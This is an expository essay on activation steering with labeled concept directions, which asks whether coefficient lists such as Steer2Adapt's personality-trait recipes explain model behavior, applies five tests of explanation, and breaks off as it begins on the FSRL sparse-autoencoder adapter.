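# When Does a Weighted Mix of Labeled Concept Directions Count as an Explanation?

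## Concept directions, coefficients and five tests of an explanation

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. In some versions, the vector is a sum of directions, each labeled with a concept such as "conscientiousness", "honesty" or "extraversion" and multiplied by a number called its coefficient. A developer searches for the coefficients that make the model do best at some task and can then print them as a short list of concepts and their coefficients.

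People who build such systems often call them interpretable because anyone can read the list. It is harder to tell whether the list explains anything. The names may fit their directions only loosely, a different list may produce the same behavior, and even an accurate list doesn't describe what the model does with the vector. To judge the claim, readers need to know something about where the directions come from, what the arithmetic does, and what an explanation of a language model is supposed to explain.

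### Activations and contrastive prompts

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds, for every token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and that vector is the activation. Each layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the update in a form that simplifies to

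h(layer n) = h(layer n−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's activation separately. Each layer adds its output to the activation, so the activation at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. A researcher can also change the activation by adding a vector to it.

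The commonest recipe for what to add is the contrastive-prompt vector, which the technical literature usually calls a difference-in-means vector. A researcher runs the model on a set of prompts that bring out some quality, runs it again on a set that brings out the opposite, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Take a toy model whose activations hold only three numbers. Two prompts asking for careful answers give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two prompts asking for careless answers give (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1), with mean (1, 2, 2). The difference is

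v₁ = (3, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 2) = (2, −1, −1)

and the researcher labels it "carefulness". The subtraction itself knows nothing of carefulness. If the careful answers also happened to be longer, whatever the model does differently for long answers would go into v₁ as well.

One can use v₁ as a detector by multiplying it entry by entry with an activation and summing the products. The average careful activation scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the average careless one scores 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. One can also steer with v₁ by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Real cases differ mainly in scale. For *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) computed such vectors from 144 example texts per concept, half of them expressing the concept. Persona vectors apply the same construction to character. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes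 an automatic pipeline that starts from a plain-language description of a trait and ends with a difference of means. The book also reports work that made ten of these vectors, one for each pole of the "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them by addition.

Combining k directions gives the steering equation:

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

Here h is the activation the model would have had, h′ the one it gets, the v's are the concept directions and the a's the coefficients. Suppose the toy model has a second direction, "formality", with v₂ = (1, 0, 2), and that the current activation is (1, 2, 3). With coefficients 0.5 and 1,

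h′ = (1, 2, 3) + 0.5 × (2, −1, −1) + 1 × (1, 0, 2) = (3, 1.5, 4.5)

A negative coefficient pushes away from the named quality. The size of a coefficient means little without the length of its vector, because halving v₁ and doubling a₁ leaves h′ unchanged. Many researchers therefore scale every direction to length one before comparing coefficients.

### Directions first, names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder supplies directions without anyone deciding in advance which concepts to look for. It is a separate network that researchers train on a large stock of a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum:

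h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector b is a constant, and each d is a feature, one direction in a dictionary that usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers. Training rewards a small gap between the original and rebuilt activations and a small number of active features. To steer, a researcher changes some of the z's. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, recommends doing this in a way that leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Its formula adds to h each feature direction multiplied by the change in its z, which is the steering equation with the changes in z as coefficients.

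Concept directions are labeled after they are learned. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training objective does not require readable directions, so a dictionary that no human could put into words would satisfy it equally well. To label a feature, a person or another language model has to look at the passages on which the feature is most active and write down what they seem to share. The usual check on a label is how well it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld note that this check cannot distinguish a label that captures what the feature does from one that captures something correlated with it, and the second kind may fail when the texts change. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic labeling, describes another problem that cannot be found by examining features one at a time. A feature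 can appear to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature activates instead.

Sparse autoencoders have no general advantage for steering. On the two Gemma-2 models that Wu and colleagues tested, simple prompting steered better than any method that edits activations, and the difference-in-means vector beat sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering. Autoencoders do offer a broad, ready-made set of directions, which might include a concept that nobody thought to look for with contrasting examples.

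### Why a short list of names looks like an explanation

Both constructions are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction is the amount of the concept present. The weak form of the hypothesis is only that some concepts are encoded this way. The strong form is that nearly all are, and that an activation is close to a weighted sum of their directions. If the strong form were true, steering would change the amounts of concepts the model already combines, and the coefficients would come close to describing the activation in the model's own terms.

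The evidence favors the weak version. Barez and colleagues support it by noting that simple linear detectors work across many models and concepts, and that steering along single directions works too. They also list evidence against the strong version, namely algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread over several interacting subspaces. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that approximate linearity is enough, since steering only needs places where adding a vector has predictable effects. This seems right for control, but explanation needs more, because a vector can push behavior the desired way without matching any quantity the model computes with.

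A weighted mix is also attractive because fine-tuning, the standard way to adapt a model, changes millions or billions of weights that have no names. Ostermann and colleagues count steering as a form of adaptation in its own right and stress that it is reversible, since setting the coefficients to zero restores the original model. Steering can also involve far fewer numbers. *Steer2Adapt* (2026), a method that mixes named trait vectors, searches over k coefficients instead of every dimension of the activation.

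*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps show how much of the adaptation comes from the named directions. The method keeps a fixed concept direction at each layer but computes its coefficient for each token from the current activation. Hsu and colleagues argue that this preserves interpretability, because training adjusts only how much of a known direction to add. As a control, they also tried random directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over eleven tasks, accuracy with varying coefficients was 86.5% for concept directions and 72.4% for random ones. With fixed coefficients, it was 65.1% and 32.0%. Random directions with varying coefficients therefore outperformed concept directions with fixed ones on this model, but not on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

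The concept directions steered better on average than random directions. As detectors of their concepts, they were right about 96% of the time across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, against 66% for random directions. But the varying coefficient comes from a second learned vector at each layer. This vector has one entry for every number in the activation, plus one extra, and none of the entries is labeled, so the label on the direction leaves out a good part of what training changed.

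### Ancestors in image recognition

The idea is older than language-model steering. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get a vector for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, trained a linear classifier to separate their activations, and took the direction perpendicular to the boundary. They then measured how the image classifier's score for "zebra" responded to a small step along that direction, and reported the share of zebra pictures for which the score went up.

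Kim and colleagues warned that even a random set of pictures yields a vector, which someone could then name. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its score differed consistently from one half. They also found that a vector can capture more than its name suggests. When they ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

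Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) introduced weighted mixes in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. An image classifier's last layer stores one vector per class, and they rewrote each class vector as a sum of labeled concept vectors with positive coefficients, plus a residual for what the concepts could not express. For one image classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 20.99% of the score, "palm" 7.57%, "tail" 6.60%, "brush" 5.72%, "sculpture" 5.17%, "sheep" 4.53% and "flower" 3.44%. The residual contributed 45.97%. Perhaps "tail" and "sheep" reflect bushes clipped into animal shapes, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm this.

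That work reports the residual, so readers can see that almost half of the score was not assigned to any labeled concept. It also uses the last layer, where the score is a linear function of the activation, so the contributions add up to the score. There is no such guarantee when someone steers a language model at a middle layer, because many nonlinear layers follow.

### What the coefficients are supposed to explain

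A named mix might explain a single output (why did the model write this line of code?), a change in behavior (why does the adapted model solve more puzzles than the original?) or a computation (by what steps does the model solve a puzzle at all?). The case is strongest for the change in behavior. The developer added a known vector and altered nothing else, so the vector caused any difference on the same input, apart from sampling randomness. It is still an open question how much of the change each named term caused. The case is weaker for a single output, which depends mostly on the prompt and the unchanged weights.

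The coefficients are least useful for explaining the model's computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a well-controlled edit supports a causal claim about the edit, but that explaining what the model does without the edit takes further evidence. Barez and colleagues likewise treat steering in general as evidence of causal influence, but not, on its own, as a mechanistic explanation, which describes which parts of the model compute what and how those steps lead to the output.

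Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a distinction that is useful for all of these. They separate an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. They imagine a system that highlights words as its reasons, choosing random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but false, for instance when a judge is weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

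Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot establish faithfulness, and that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. Both points apply to a list of named coefficients. "More conscientiousness made the model better at logic puzzles" is very plausible because we would say the same of a person, so we should want evidence other than its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. It is more sensible to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

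### The five tests

An explanation by named coefficients can fail in several separate ways, and each needs its own test. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods in general, which overlap with these tests but don't match them one to one.

| Test | Question | Nearest dimension in Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Is the name true of the direction? | Causal validity, especially specificity |
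| Uniqueness | Would other coefficients do as well, and do these survive small changes in the set-up? | Stability |
| Removal | Does taking out a term remove the effect credited to it? | Causal validity, especially necessity |
| Prediction | Do the coefficients forecast behavior on new inputs? | Attribution faithfulness; human interpretability |
| Mechanism | Is there an account of how later layers turn the shift into behavior? | Completeness, in part |

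Labeling a direction with a concept implies that the direction tracks the concept in the model's activations and that adding the direction produces the concept in the output. Either can be true without the other. Hsu and colleagues' random directions could steer the output but detected concepts poorly. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of risk-taking in language models, starts from the reverse case, in which a variable can be read from the activations but has no effect on what the model does. For tracking, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected examples, and as well supported only if it survives near misses. By that standard, a "tennis" direction should not respond to badminton.

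The uniqueness test fails if two quite different lists of coefficients give the same improvement, for example one heavy on conscientiousness and the other on calm. Saying "conscientiousness did it" would then reflect which list the search happened to find as much as a fact about the model. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that finding one direction that controls refusal, a model's tendency to turn down requests, does not show that it is the only such direction or that it captures everything about refusal. There is also a proof that behavior alone cannot uniquely determine a steering vector. Stability is the weaker requirement that the coefficients change little when someone rewords the prompts or restarts the search from another random seed.

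Nonlinearity complicates the removal test. In the toy model, the first number of the activation was 1 and each of the two terms added 1 to it. A later neuron might subtract 2 from that number and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. With carefulness or formality alone, the number is 2 and the neuron outputs 0. With both, the number is 3 and the neuron outputs 1. Removing either term removes the whole effect, so a researcher who credits each term with the effect lost by its removal will assign twice as much credit as there is effect. Redundancy causes the opposite error. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a model with parallel pathways can lose a feature it uses and behave as before. A good removal test therefore removes terms in combination as well as singly, and compares the results with those of removing random directions of the same size.

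The prediction test is whether someone holding the coefficients can say what the model will do next. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how often people forecast the model's behavior correctly with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. Prediction can be hard even with one labeled direction. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a model completing the sentence "My favorite sport is" chose baseball. With a tennis-labeled feature turned up to a coefficient of 1, it switched to soccer and never mentioned tennis, which appeared only at a coefficient of 2. The label roughly matched the eventual result, but nobody would have guessed soccer from it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) relates the success of steering, across 24 pairs of opposed concepts, to a measure of how directly each concept is accessible to the model's output. This allows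 some forecasting, but it requires a separate measurement on the model, which a reader of the coefficients alone would not have.

The mechanism test is the most demanding. Researchers have some explanations that pass it, mostly for small behaviors. For example, after the sequence A B C A B, a model can predict C using two attention heads (units that copy information between tokens). An earlier head marks each token with the identity of the one before it, so C is marked with B. At the second B, a later head finds the token with that mark and raises the probability of C. Barez and colleagues report that this circuit is sufficient for the behavior in a two-layer model without MLPs. A list such as "0.5 carefulness, 1 formality" doesn't describe a mechanism in this way. To do so, researchers would have to trace which later parts of the model read the added vector, with techniques such as causal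 abstraction, which checks a simple causal model against the network's internals.

A vector can also have the right effect without acting through the model's usual pathway. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and others, in which a direction combines two components. One component varies with the concept but has no connection to the output, while the other is strongly connected to the output but normally inactive. Replacing the activation's value along the combined direction with its value from another input carries the concept's signal from the disconnected component into the inactive one. The answer then changes as one would expect from the label, but through a path the unedited model never uses.

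## A recipe of personality traits for coding and logic tasks

The five tests are easiest to apply when developers choose the names before the search and then publish the coefficients. Pengrui Han, Xueqiang Xu and colleagues did both in *Steer2Adapt*, released in February 2026. Their method raises a model's score on a task by adding a mix of five personality traits to its activations. They call the mix a recipe and present the method as transparent. For one coding task, the recipe amounted to more conscientiousness and less openness.

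### From character descriptions to five coefficients

Han and colleagues assume that a few behavioral qualities govern how well a model does across a domain of tasks. For reasoning, they used the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made each vector from prompts that begin "Act as if you're" and then describe someone at one end of the trait. For conscientiousness, one prompt describes someone "very reliable, hardworking, punctual, and detail-oriented", and an opposing prompt describes someone "extremely careless, lazy, unreliable, and inattentive to details". Each end of a trait has three such descriptions. The researchers combined these with a small set of templates unrelated to any task and computed a contrastive-prompt vector from the two sides, which takes under five minutes per vector on one graphics processor. They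 made five more vectors in the same way for safety tasks, using qualities such as fairness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

To fit the model to a task, they use 12 examples, balanced between questions that the model already answers correctly and questions that it gets wrong. A candidate recipe is a set of five coefficients, each between −2 and 2. They add the resulting vector at every second layer from 8 to 24 (an appendix also lists layer 26) and score the recipe:

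score = gains on the wrong examples − penalties on the right examples

The gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer. The penalty is about 20 if a right answer becomes wrong, and about 10 if the model's lead for the right answer shrinks by more than a small tolerance. Suppose a recipe raises the log-probability of the correct answer by 2 on each of six examples the model got wrong, which makes each correct answer about seven times as likely. The recipe earns 12 points. If it also shrinks the lead by more than the tolerance on one example the model got right, it loses 10 and ends at 2. If it turns that answer wrong, it loses 20 for the flip and 10 for the lost lead, and ends at −18, which is worse than the score of 0 for leaving the model unchanged.

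The search uses Bayesian optimization. The program scores 50 recipes spread over the whole range, then fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the coefficients. It uses that model to choose the next 350 recipes one at a time, for 400 trials in all.

The search doesn't use the vectors' names. Renaming "conscientiousness" to "vector 2" would not change the five numbers the program returns. The names matter when the researchers decide which vectors to make and when a person reads the result.

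### Gains on nine tasks

Han and colleagues tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The reasoning tasks are short. In "Logic", the model judges whether a conclusion follows from some if-then statements. In "Game", it counts how often a letter occurs in a string. Han and colleagues describe "Code" as code generation, but in the prompt they printed, the model is given a Python function and has to say what value it returns. The safety tasks are multiple-choice questions that the model must answer with a single letter.

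| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.11 → 72.25 | 71.15 → 76.25 | 49.49 → 52.65 |
| Social | 72.31 → 73.14 | 80.83 → 81.10 | 56.87 → 57.45 |
| Arithmetic | 59.62 → 61.60 | 64.98 → 67.07 | 57.59 → 60.24 |
| Logic | 64.57 → 69.27 | 79.45 → 79.68 | 66.90 → 67.89 |
| Game | 53.95 → 58.00 | 59.62 → 61.30 | 48.89 → 50.33 |
| Refusal | 86.54 → 91.84 | 80.52 → 88.52 | 49.73 → 79.22 |
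| Sycophancy | 72.64 → 84.29 | 62.66 → 65.93 | 81.95 → 84.68 |
| Hallucination | 64.58 → 70.54 | 70.84 → 71.71 | 46.18 → 54.02 |
| Bias | 69.20 → 70.95 | 84.36 → 86.34 | 48.63 → 51.78 |

All 27 scores went up, which none of the rival methods achieved. The reported average improvement of 8.2% seems to be relative to the starting scores, since the gains in the table average 4.6 points, or 7.8% of each model's starting score. Mistral's gain on refusal accounts for almost a quarter of the total gain, and six of the gains are smaller than one point.

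The logic results are weaker than the coding results. Over five runs, Qwen gained 0.23 points with a standard deviation of 0.35, and Mistral gained 0.99 with a standard deviation of 1.51, so there may be little improvement in either model for a recipe to explain. Only Llama improved by much, and its score varied by 3.58 points from run to run.

One baseline helps show whether a mix is necessary. It tries each of the five vectors alone at four strengths and keeps the vector and strength that do best on the 12 examples. On Llama's coding task it scored 67.00, a gain of 7.89 points, compared with 13.14 for the full recipe. Han and colleagues don't report which trait the baseline chose, or whether it chose the same one in all five runs. Those details would help show whether conscientiousness deserves credit for the improvement.

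### The case for transparency

The abstract of *Steer2Adapt* listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the method as "data-efficient, stable, and transparent". There is a good case for calling it transparent. The whole intervention consists of five vectors and five numbers. Anyone can read the prompts behind the vectors, and those prompts contain nothing about the tasks, so the researchers could not have fitted the directions to the tests. The researchers also named the traits before finding the directions, whereas the name of a sparse autoencoder's feature is somebody's guess about a direction that already exists. For coding, the search produced a mix with more conscientiousness and less openness, which resembles advice a person might have given, to be orderly and stay focused when there is one right answer.

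Han and colleagues also limit their claims. They set aside "full mechanistic interpretability", ask only whether the recipes correspond to dimensions that people understand, and conclude that steering can have an intuitive interpretation "in some settings". It would therefore be unfair to fault them for failing the mechanism test. The label, uniqueness, removal and prediction tests still apply, because a reader who takes "conscientiousness improved the coding score" at face value assumes that the recipe passes all four.

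Another baseline in the paper gives some reason to doubt that a lack of care was holding the models back on coding. It puts task instructions in the prompt, which for coding tell the model that it is a code expert and should carefully analyze the function step by step. If a lack of care were the problem, one would expect these instructions to help at least a little, but Llama's score fell from 59.11 to 57.93, while Qwen's (71.15 to 71.12) and Mistral's (49.49 to 49.65) hardly moved. This is weak evidence, because a model that must answer at once has no room to work step by step, and a vector may convey care better than a sentence does. A closer comparison would put the trait prompt itself, "Act as if you're extremely conscientious", before each coding question.

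### When the recipe does not fit the names

The bias task uses questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In one example, Patricia and Michael often go to the gym together, and the question is who is weak. The right answer is that one can't tell. The search turned fairness down and relied most on honesty, though a reader of the trait names would expect it to turn fairness up.

Han and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to entanglement, by which they mean both correlations between directions and trade-offs in which improving one kind of behavior makes another worse. They argue that if the safety directions were independent, one could simply add them all up, but in practice that does not work. They may well be right about the entanglement, but they invoke it only after a recipe has failed to make sense. They count a recipe that fits the names as evidence of transparency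 and one that does not as evidence of entangled directions, so no recipe could count against the names.

It is also very easy to find a fit. If the coding recipe had instead combined high openness with low conscientiousness, plenty of people would say that programming needs exactly the kind of person described in the openness prompts, someone "creative, reflective, and eager to explore new ideas". The bias recipe can be justified too. An honest person admits to not knowing who is weak, so perhaps honesty is the right trait for BBQ. That explanation sounds reasonable, but nothing in the experiment supports it over entanglement.

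The recipes also differ from model to model. An appendix plots the coefficients for every task on each of the three models, and the same task often gets a very different recipe. Han and colleagues write that a direction's contribution "cannot be inferred solely from the semantic interpretation of concepts". This is a large concession, because readers of the coefficients have only that interpretation to go on. The concept names could still explain the differences if the models start from different places. A model that is careless by default would gain from conscientiousness, while one that is already careful would not. One could test this by measuring how far each model's activations already lie along the conscientiousness direction and checking whether the models with the lowest values get the largest coefficients. The paper takes the differences as a reason to run a new search for each model,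 which is sensible engineering but leaves open whether the names explain the differences.

Readers also can't predict a vector's side effects from the trait names. The researchers measured how the steering vectors changed the models' accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. The letter-counting vector improved performance on its own task by 5.2% but lowered BLiMP accuracy by 4.18%. The logic vector improved performance on its task by 8.0% and lowered BLiMP accuracy by only 0.82%. Both vectors are mixtures of the same five traits, and it is hard to see how anyone could have told from the coefficients which would lower grammar accuracy more.

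The trait readings would be testable if someone wrote down the expected signs before running the search. An even simpler test would be to give people the five reasoning recipes for one model, with the task names removed, and ask them to match each recipe to its task. Guessing would get one of the five right on average, so consistently higher scores would show that the trait names carry information about the tasks.

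### What the trait prompts describe

The prompts in the appendix raise problems for the label test even without an experiment. The positive prompts for "Neuroticism" describe a person who is "extremely calm, emotionally stable, resilient, and even-tempered", and the negative ones describe someone anxious and moody. A positive coefficient on this vector therefore pushes the model toward calm, the opposite of neuroticism. "Hallucination" is also reversed, with positive prompts that describe care with facts and negative prompts that describe making things up. "Sycophancy" is not reversed, and its positive prompts describe agreeing with the user. Han and colleagues do not say whether their plots flip the sign for the first two, so a reader who sees a high value for neuroticism on some task can't tell whether the recipe made the model calmer or more anxious.

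The list of safety concepts isn't consistent either. The main text names fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness, while the prompt tables cover fairness, sycophancy, safety, hallucination and honesty. "Safety" is probably the same concept as "refusal", since its prompts are about declining harmful requests. But the tables have nothing for lawfulness, and the main text omits honesty, which the researchers report as the largest contributor to the bias recipe. The tables most likely describe the vectors that the researchers used. Still, the explanation consists entirely of these names, so a mix-up matters more here than in an ordinary list of settings.

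Several of the safety prompts also overlap. Honesty contrasts "honest" with "untruthful", the positive side of "Hallucination" includes "only providing verified information", and the negative side of "Sycophancy" includes "providing accurate information". Because all three contrasts have a lot to do with getting facts right, their vectors may well be correlated, and a search could then shift weight from one to another without changing the sum very much. In that case, a finding that "Honesty contributed most" would depend partly on which of the three the search happened to use.

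Similarly, the negative prompts for conscientiousness ask for a character who is careless and inattentive to details, which on a test question is close to asking for wrong answers. The direction from the negative prompts to the positive ones may therefore contain a good deal of competence along with the personality trait. If so, "more conscientiousness" would help with coding because it includes competence, which is a less interesting reason than the name suggests.

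The sizes of the coefficients are also hard to compare, because the meaning of each depends on the length of its vector. Han and colleagues mention no rescaling to a common length, and the lengths may well differ because the prompts are uneven. Each side of fairness has three long descriptions, while each side of honesty has one word.

The researchers also report no test of whether the vectors produce the traits. One could test this by steering the model with the conscientiousness vector alone and having people or another model judge its writing for orderliness and attention to detail. They mention behavioral and psychological evaluation as future work.

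### Whether other directions would do

If the trait names explain the gains, directions with unrelated names should not produce them. Han and colleagues tested this on Llama by running the same search with the safety vectors on the reasoning tasks. They also tried two versions in which they added a few distracting vectors to the five traits, some from the safety set and one for optimism.

| Directions available to the search | Code | Social | Arithmetic | Logic | Game |
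|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 59.11 | 72.31 | 59.62 | 64.57 | 53.95 |
| Five traits | 72.25 | 73.14 | 61.60 | 69.27 | 58.00 |
| Safety vectors | 65.38 | 69.48 | 57.63 | 65.38 | 55.46 |
| Traits and distractors, version 1 | 73.38 | 73.80 | 61.84 | 65.02 | 57.39 |
| Traits and distractors, version 2 | 71.68 | 74.01 | 62.09 | 62.94 | 58.26 |

The researchers conclude that the mismatched vectors, which represent safety concepts such as fairness and sycophancy, cause "substantial performance degradation across all reasoning tasks". These vectors did score lower than the trait vectors on every task, but compared with the unsteered model, they lowered scores on two tasks and raised them on the other three. They raised the code score by 6.27 points, nearly half the gain from the personality traits. However, the entries for code and logic have the same score (65.38) and standard deviation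 (6.53), so one of them may be a copying error. The letter-counting game doesn't have this problem, and there the safety vectors raised the score by 1.51 points, compared with 4.05 for the personality traits.

So the choice of directions matters, which is evidence in favor of the trait vectors but weaker evidence that their names are accurate. The two sets differ in many ways besides their names, including vector length and how strongly they affect a model's answers in general. Some of the improvement also evidently comes from having any five adjustable directions and a search that keeps what works.

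The distractors had little effect on the average score, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness. The exception was logic, where Llama's score with the second version dropped from 69.27 to 62.94, below the unsteered model's score. The search could have recovered the original recipe by setting the extra coefficients to zero. Instead, it evidently found a recipe that did at least as well on 12 examples but worse on the test. This makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from any single logic recipe.

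Han and colleagues also tested Llama on the safety tasks with task vectors in place of concept vectors. Earlier researchers had derived these task vectors from related safety tasks, and they don't correspond to any concept. They gained 0.72 points on refusal, compared with 5.30 for the concept vectors, and 4.50 on sycophancy, compared with 11.65. They came closer on hallucination, with 3.86 compared with 5.96. On bias, where the recipe made the least sense, the two sets scored about the same, at 69.68 and 69.67. However, the main results give the concept vectors 70.95 on that task, and the paper does not explain the difference.

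A vector can change a model's answers systematically without acting on the concept it is named after. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* with two correctness vectors, one made from BBQ and one from SafetyBench, a set of safety questions. For each, they took pairs of right and wrong answers, recorded the model's activation at the end of each answer, and averaged the differences. Then they added the vector to Gemma-3-4B and measured how the probabilities of right and wrong answers to questions from the same dataset changed. On both datasets, the answer the model already leaned toward gained more, whether it was right or wrong. Each vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference, and it looked like a correctness vector only where the model was mostly right to begin with.

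Yu and colleagues found a matching result for detection. They trained a linear detector to tell which of two answers a model considers more likely, using only pairs in which both answers were wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the answer that the detector scored highest for Qwen2.5-7B was correct 78% of the time. A detector trained on the pairs with the largest gaps in likelihood, whether or not the answers were wrong, reached 79%. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token gave the correct answer 50% of the time. Someone who saw only the 78% might reasonably name the direction "truth", even though the detector was trained only on wrong answers.

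This does not explain the gains in *Steer2Adapt*, because strengthening the answer that is already ahead can't turn a wrong choice into a right one, and because the vectors there come from character prompts. But it does show why a better score on multiple-choice questions isn't enough to confirm that a vector's name is accurate. Some recipes may simply correct a habit of answering, such as choosing "A" or "Yes" too often, and a search using 12 examples would favor them. Reordering the options on the test questions would reveal this, which is why Yu and colleagues average over different orders.

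### Random directions and repeated searches

The most informative control would run the same search, with the same 12 examples, on five random vectors with the same lengths as the trait vectors, measure the score on the test questions, and repeat this with many fresh sets of vectors. Han and colleagues do not report such a control. It would not be hard to run, since each search needs 400 trials on 12 questions, or 4,800 short answers.

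*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this kind of comparison for interpretability methods in general. (The title alludes to a brain-scanning study in which careless statistics found signs of thought in a dead fish.) The idea is to apply a method many times to randomized versions of the computation, where there is nothing meaningful to find, and see how often the result looks as good as the real one. Applied to recipes, the calculation would be

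p = (1 + random sets that score at least as well as the traits) / (1 + random sets tried)

If 99 random sets all did worse than the traits, p would be 0.01. Shuffling the trait names is a similar check on the readings. Five names can be assigned to five coefficients in 120 ways, and if judges found most of the shuffled recipes as sensible as the real one, the fact that the real one seems sensible would be very weak evidence for it.

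Hsu and colleagues provide some evidence from their own steering tasks of how random directions would do here. On Llama-3.1-8B, a random direction at each layer with one fixed coefficient averaged 24.7%, against 73.8% for concept directions. *Steer2Adapt* also uses fixed coefficients, so this favors the trait vectors. But many of Hsu and colleagues' tasks required a complete change in behavior, such as writing C++ without being asked, and a gain of two or three points on short questions is easier to achieve. A search over five random directions also has more freedom than a single coefficient. When they let the coefficient vary with the text, random directions became competitive with concept directions on six of the 11 tasks, including math word problems and programming. I would guess that random sets would beat the unsteered model on some tasks but fall well short of the traits on Llama's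 coding task.

The missing repeat measurements are a more serious gap, because Han and colleagues already have the data. They ran every experiment five times and report how much the scores varied, which is what they mean when they call the method stable. They do not report how much the coefficients varied. Similar scores don't show that the coefficients were similar, since five quite different recipes can all score about 72 on the coding task.

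Coefficients could easily be less stable than scores. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) found similar instability in vectors that were trained directly. In one task, the model had to learn which mathematical function an invented codename stood for, and adding a trained vector at the codename was enough to teach it. Five training runs with different random seeds produced vectors that did the same job but had low cosine similarity to one another. Those runs could use the whole activation space. A search limited to five trait vectors is much more constrained, so its recipes may agree better, but if the traits are correlated, it could still raise one coefficient and lower another with little effect on the result. Reporting all five coding recipes would show whether conscientiousness was high in each of them or only in the one plotted.

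## Preference training rewritten as labeled features

*Steer2Adapt*'s recipes are short because Han and colleagues chose five traits in advance and kept the coefficients fixed while the model ran. Preference training, which tunes a model toward answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate more highly, changes a model more broadly. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to express that change in labeled directions too. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small adapter that raises or lowers the features of a sparse autoencoder at every token. They also removed groups of features from the finished adapter and measured the damage, which provides direct evidence for the removal test.

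### The adapter and its threshold

Ferrao and colleagues used two sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, with roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters, and public autoencoders with about 65,000 and 16,000 features. At layer 12, the autoencoder turns the current activation h into a list of feature values. The adapter takes the same activation and computes one score per feature:

s = Wh + c

W is a learned table of numbers and c a learned list of constants. A threshold τ then turns each score into a change in that feature's value:

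change = sign(s) × max(|s| − τ, 0)

Any score between −τ and τ produces no change. For every other score, the change is the score moved toward zero by τ. If τ is 0.5, scores of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.2 become changes of 0, 0.4 and −0.7. If the third feature's current value is 0.2, lowering it by 0.7 would make it negative. The autoencoder's features are never negative, so it stops at 0. The system multiplies each resulting change by its feature's direction and adds them all to the activation. This is the steering equation with a new set of coefficients at every token.

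A penalty on the total size of the changes also limits how many features the adapter changes. The final 2B adapter changed 95 features per token on average, about 0.15% of the dictionary. That is sparse for an autoencoder, but a 300-token answer would still come with about 28,500 coefficients, which is a long list to read. The table W has about 150 million entries on the 2B model, none of them labeled. The labels can therefore describe what the adapter adds to an activation, but not the rule that selects it. Hsu and colleagues' varying coefficients had the same problem.

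### What the training loss measures

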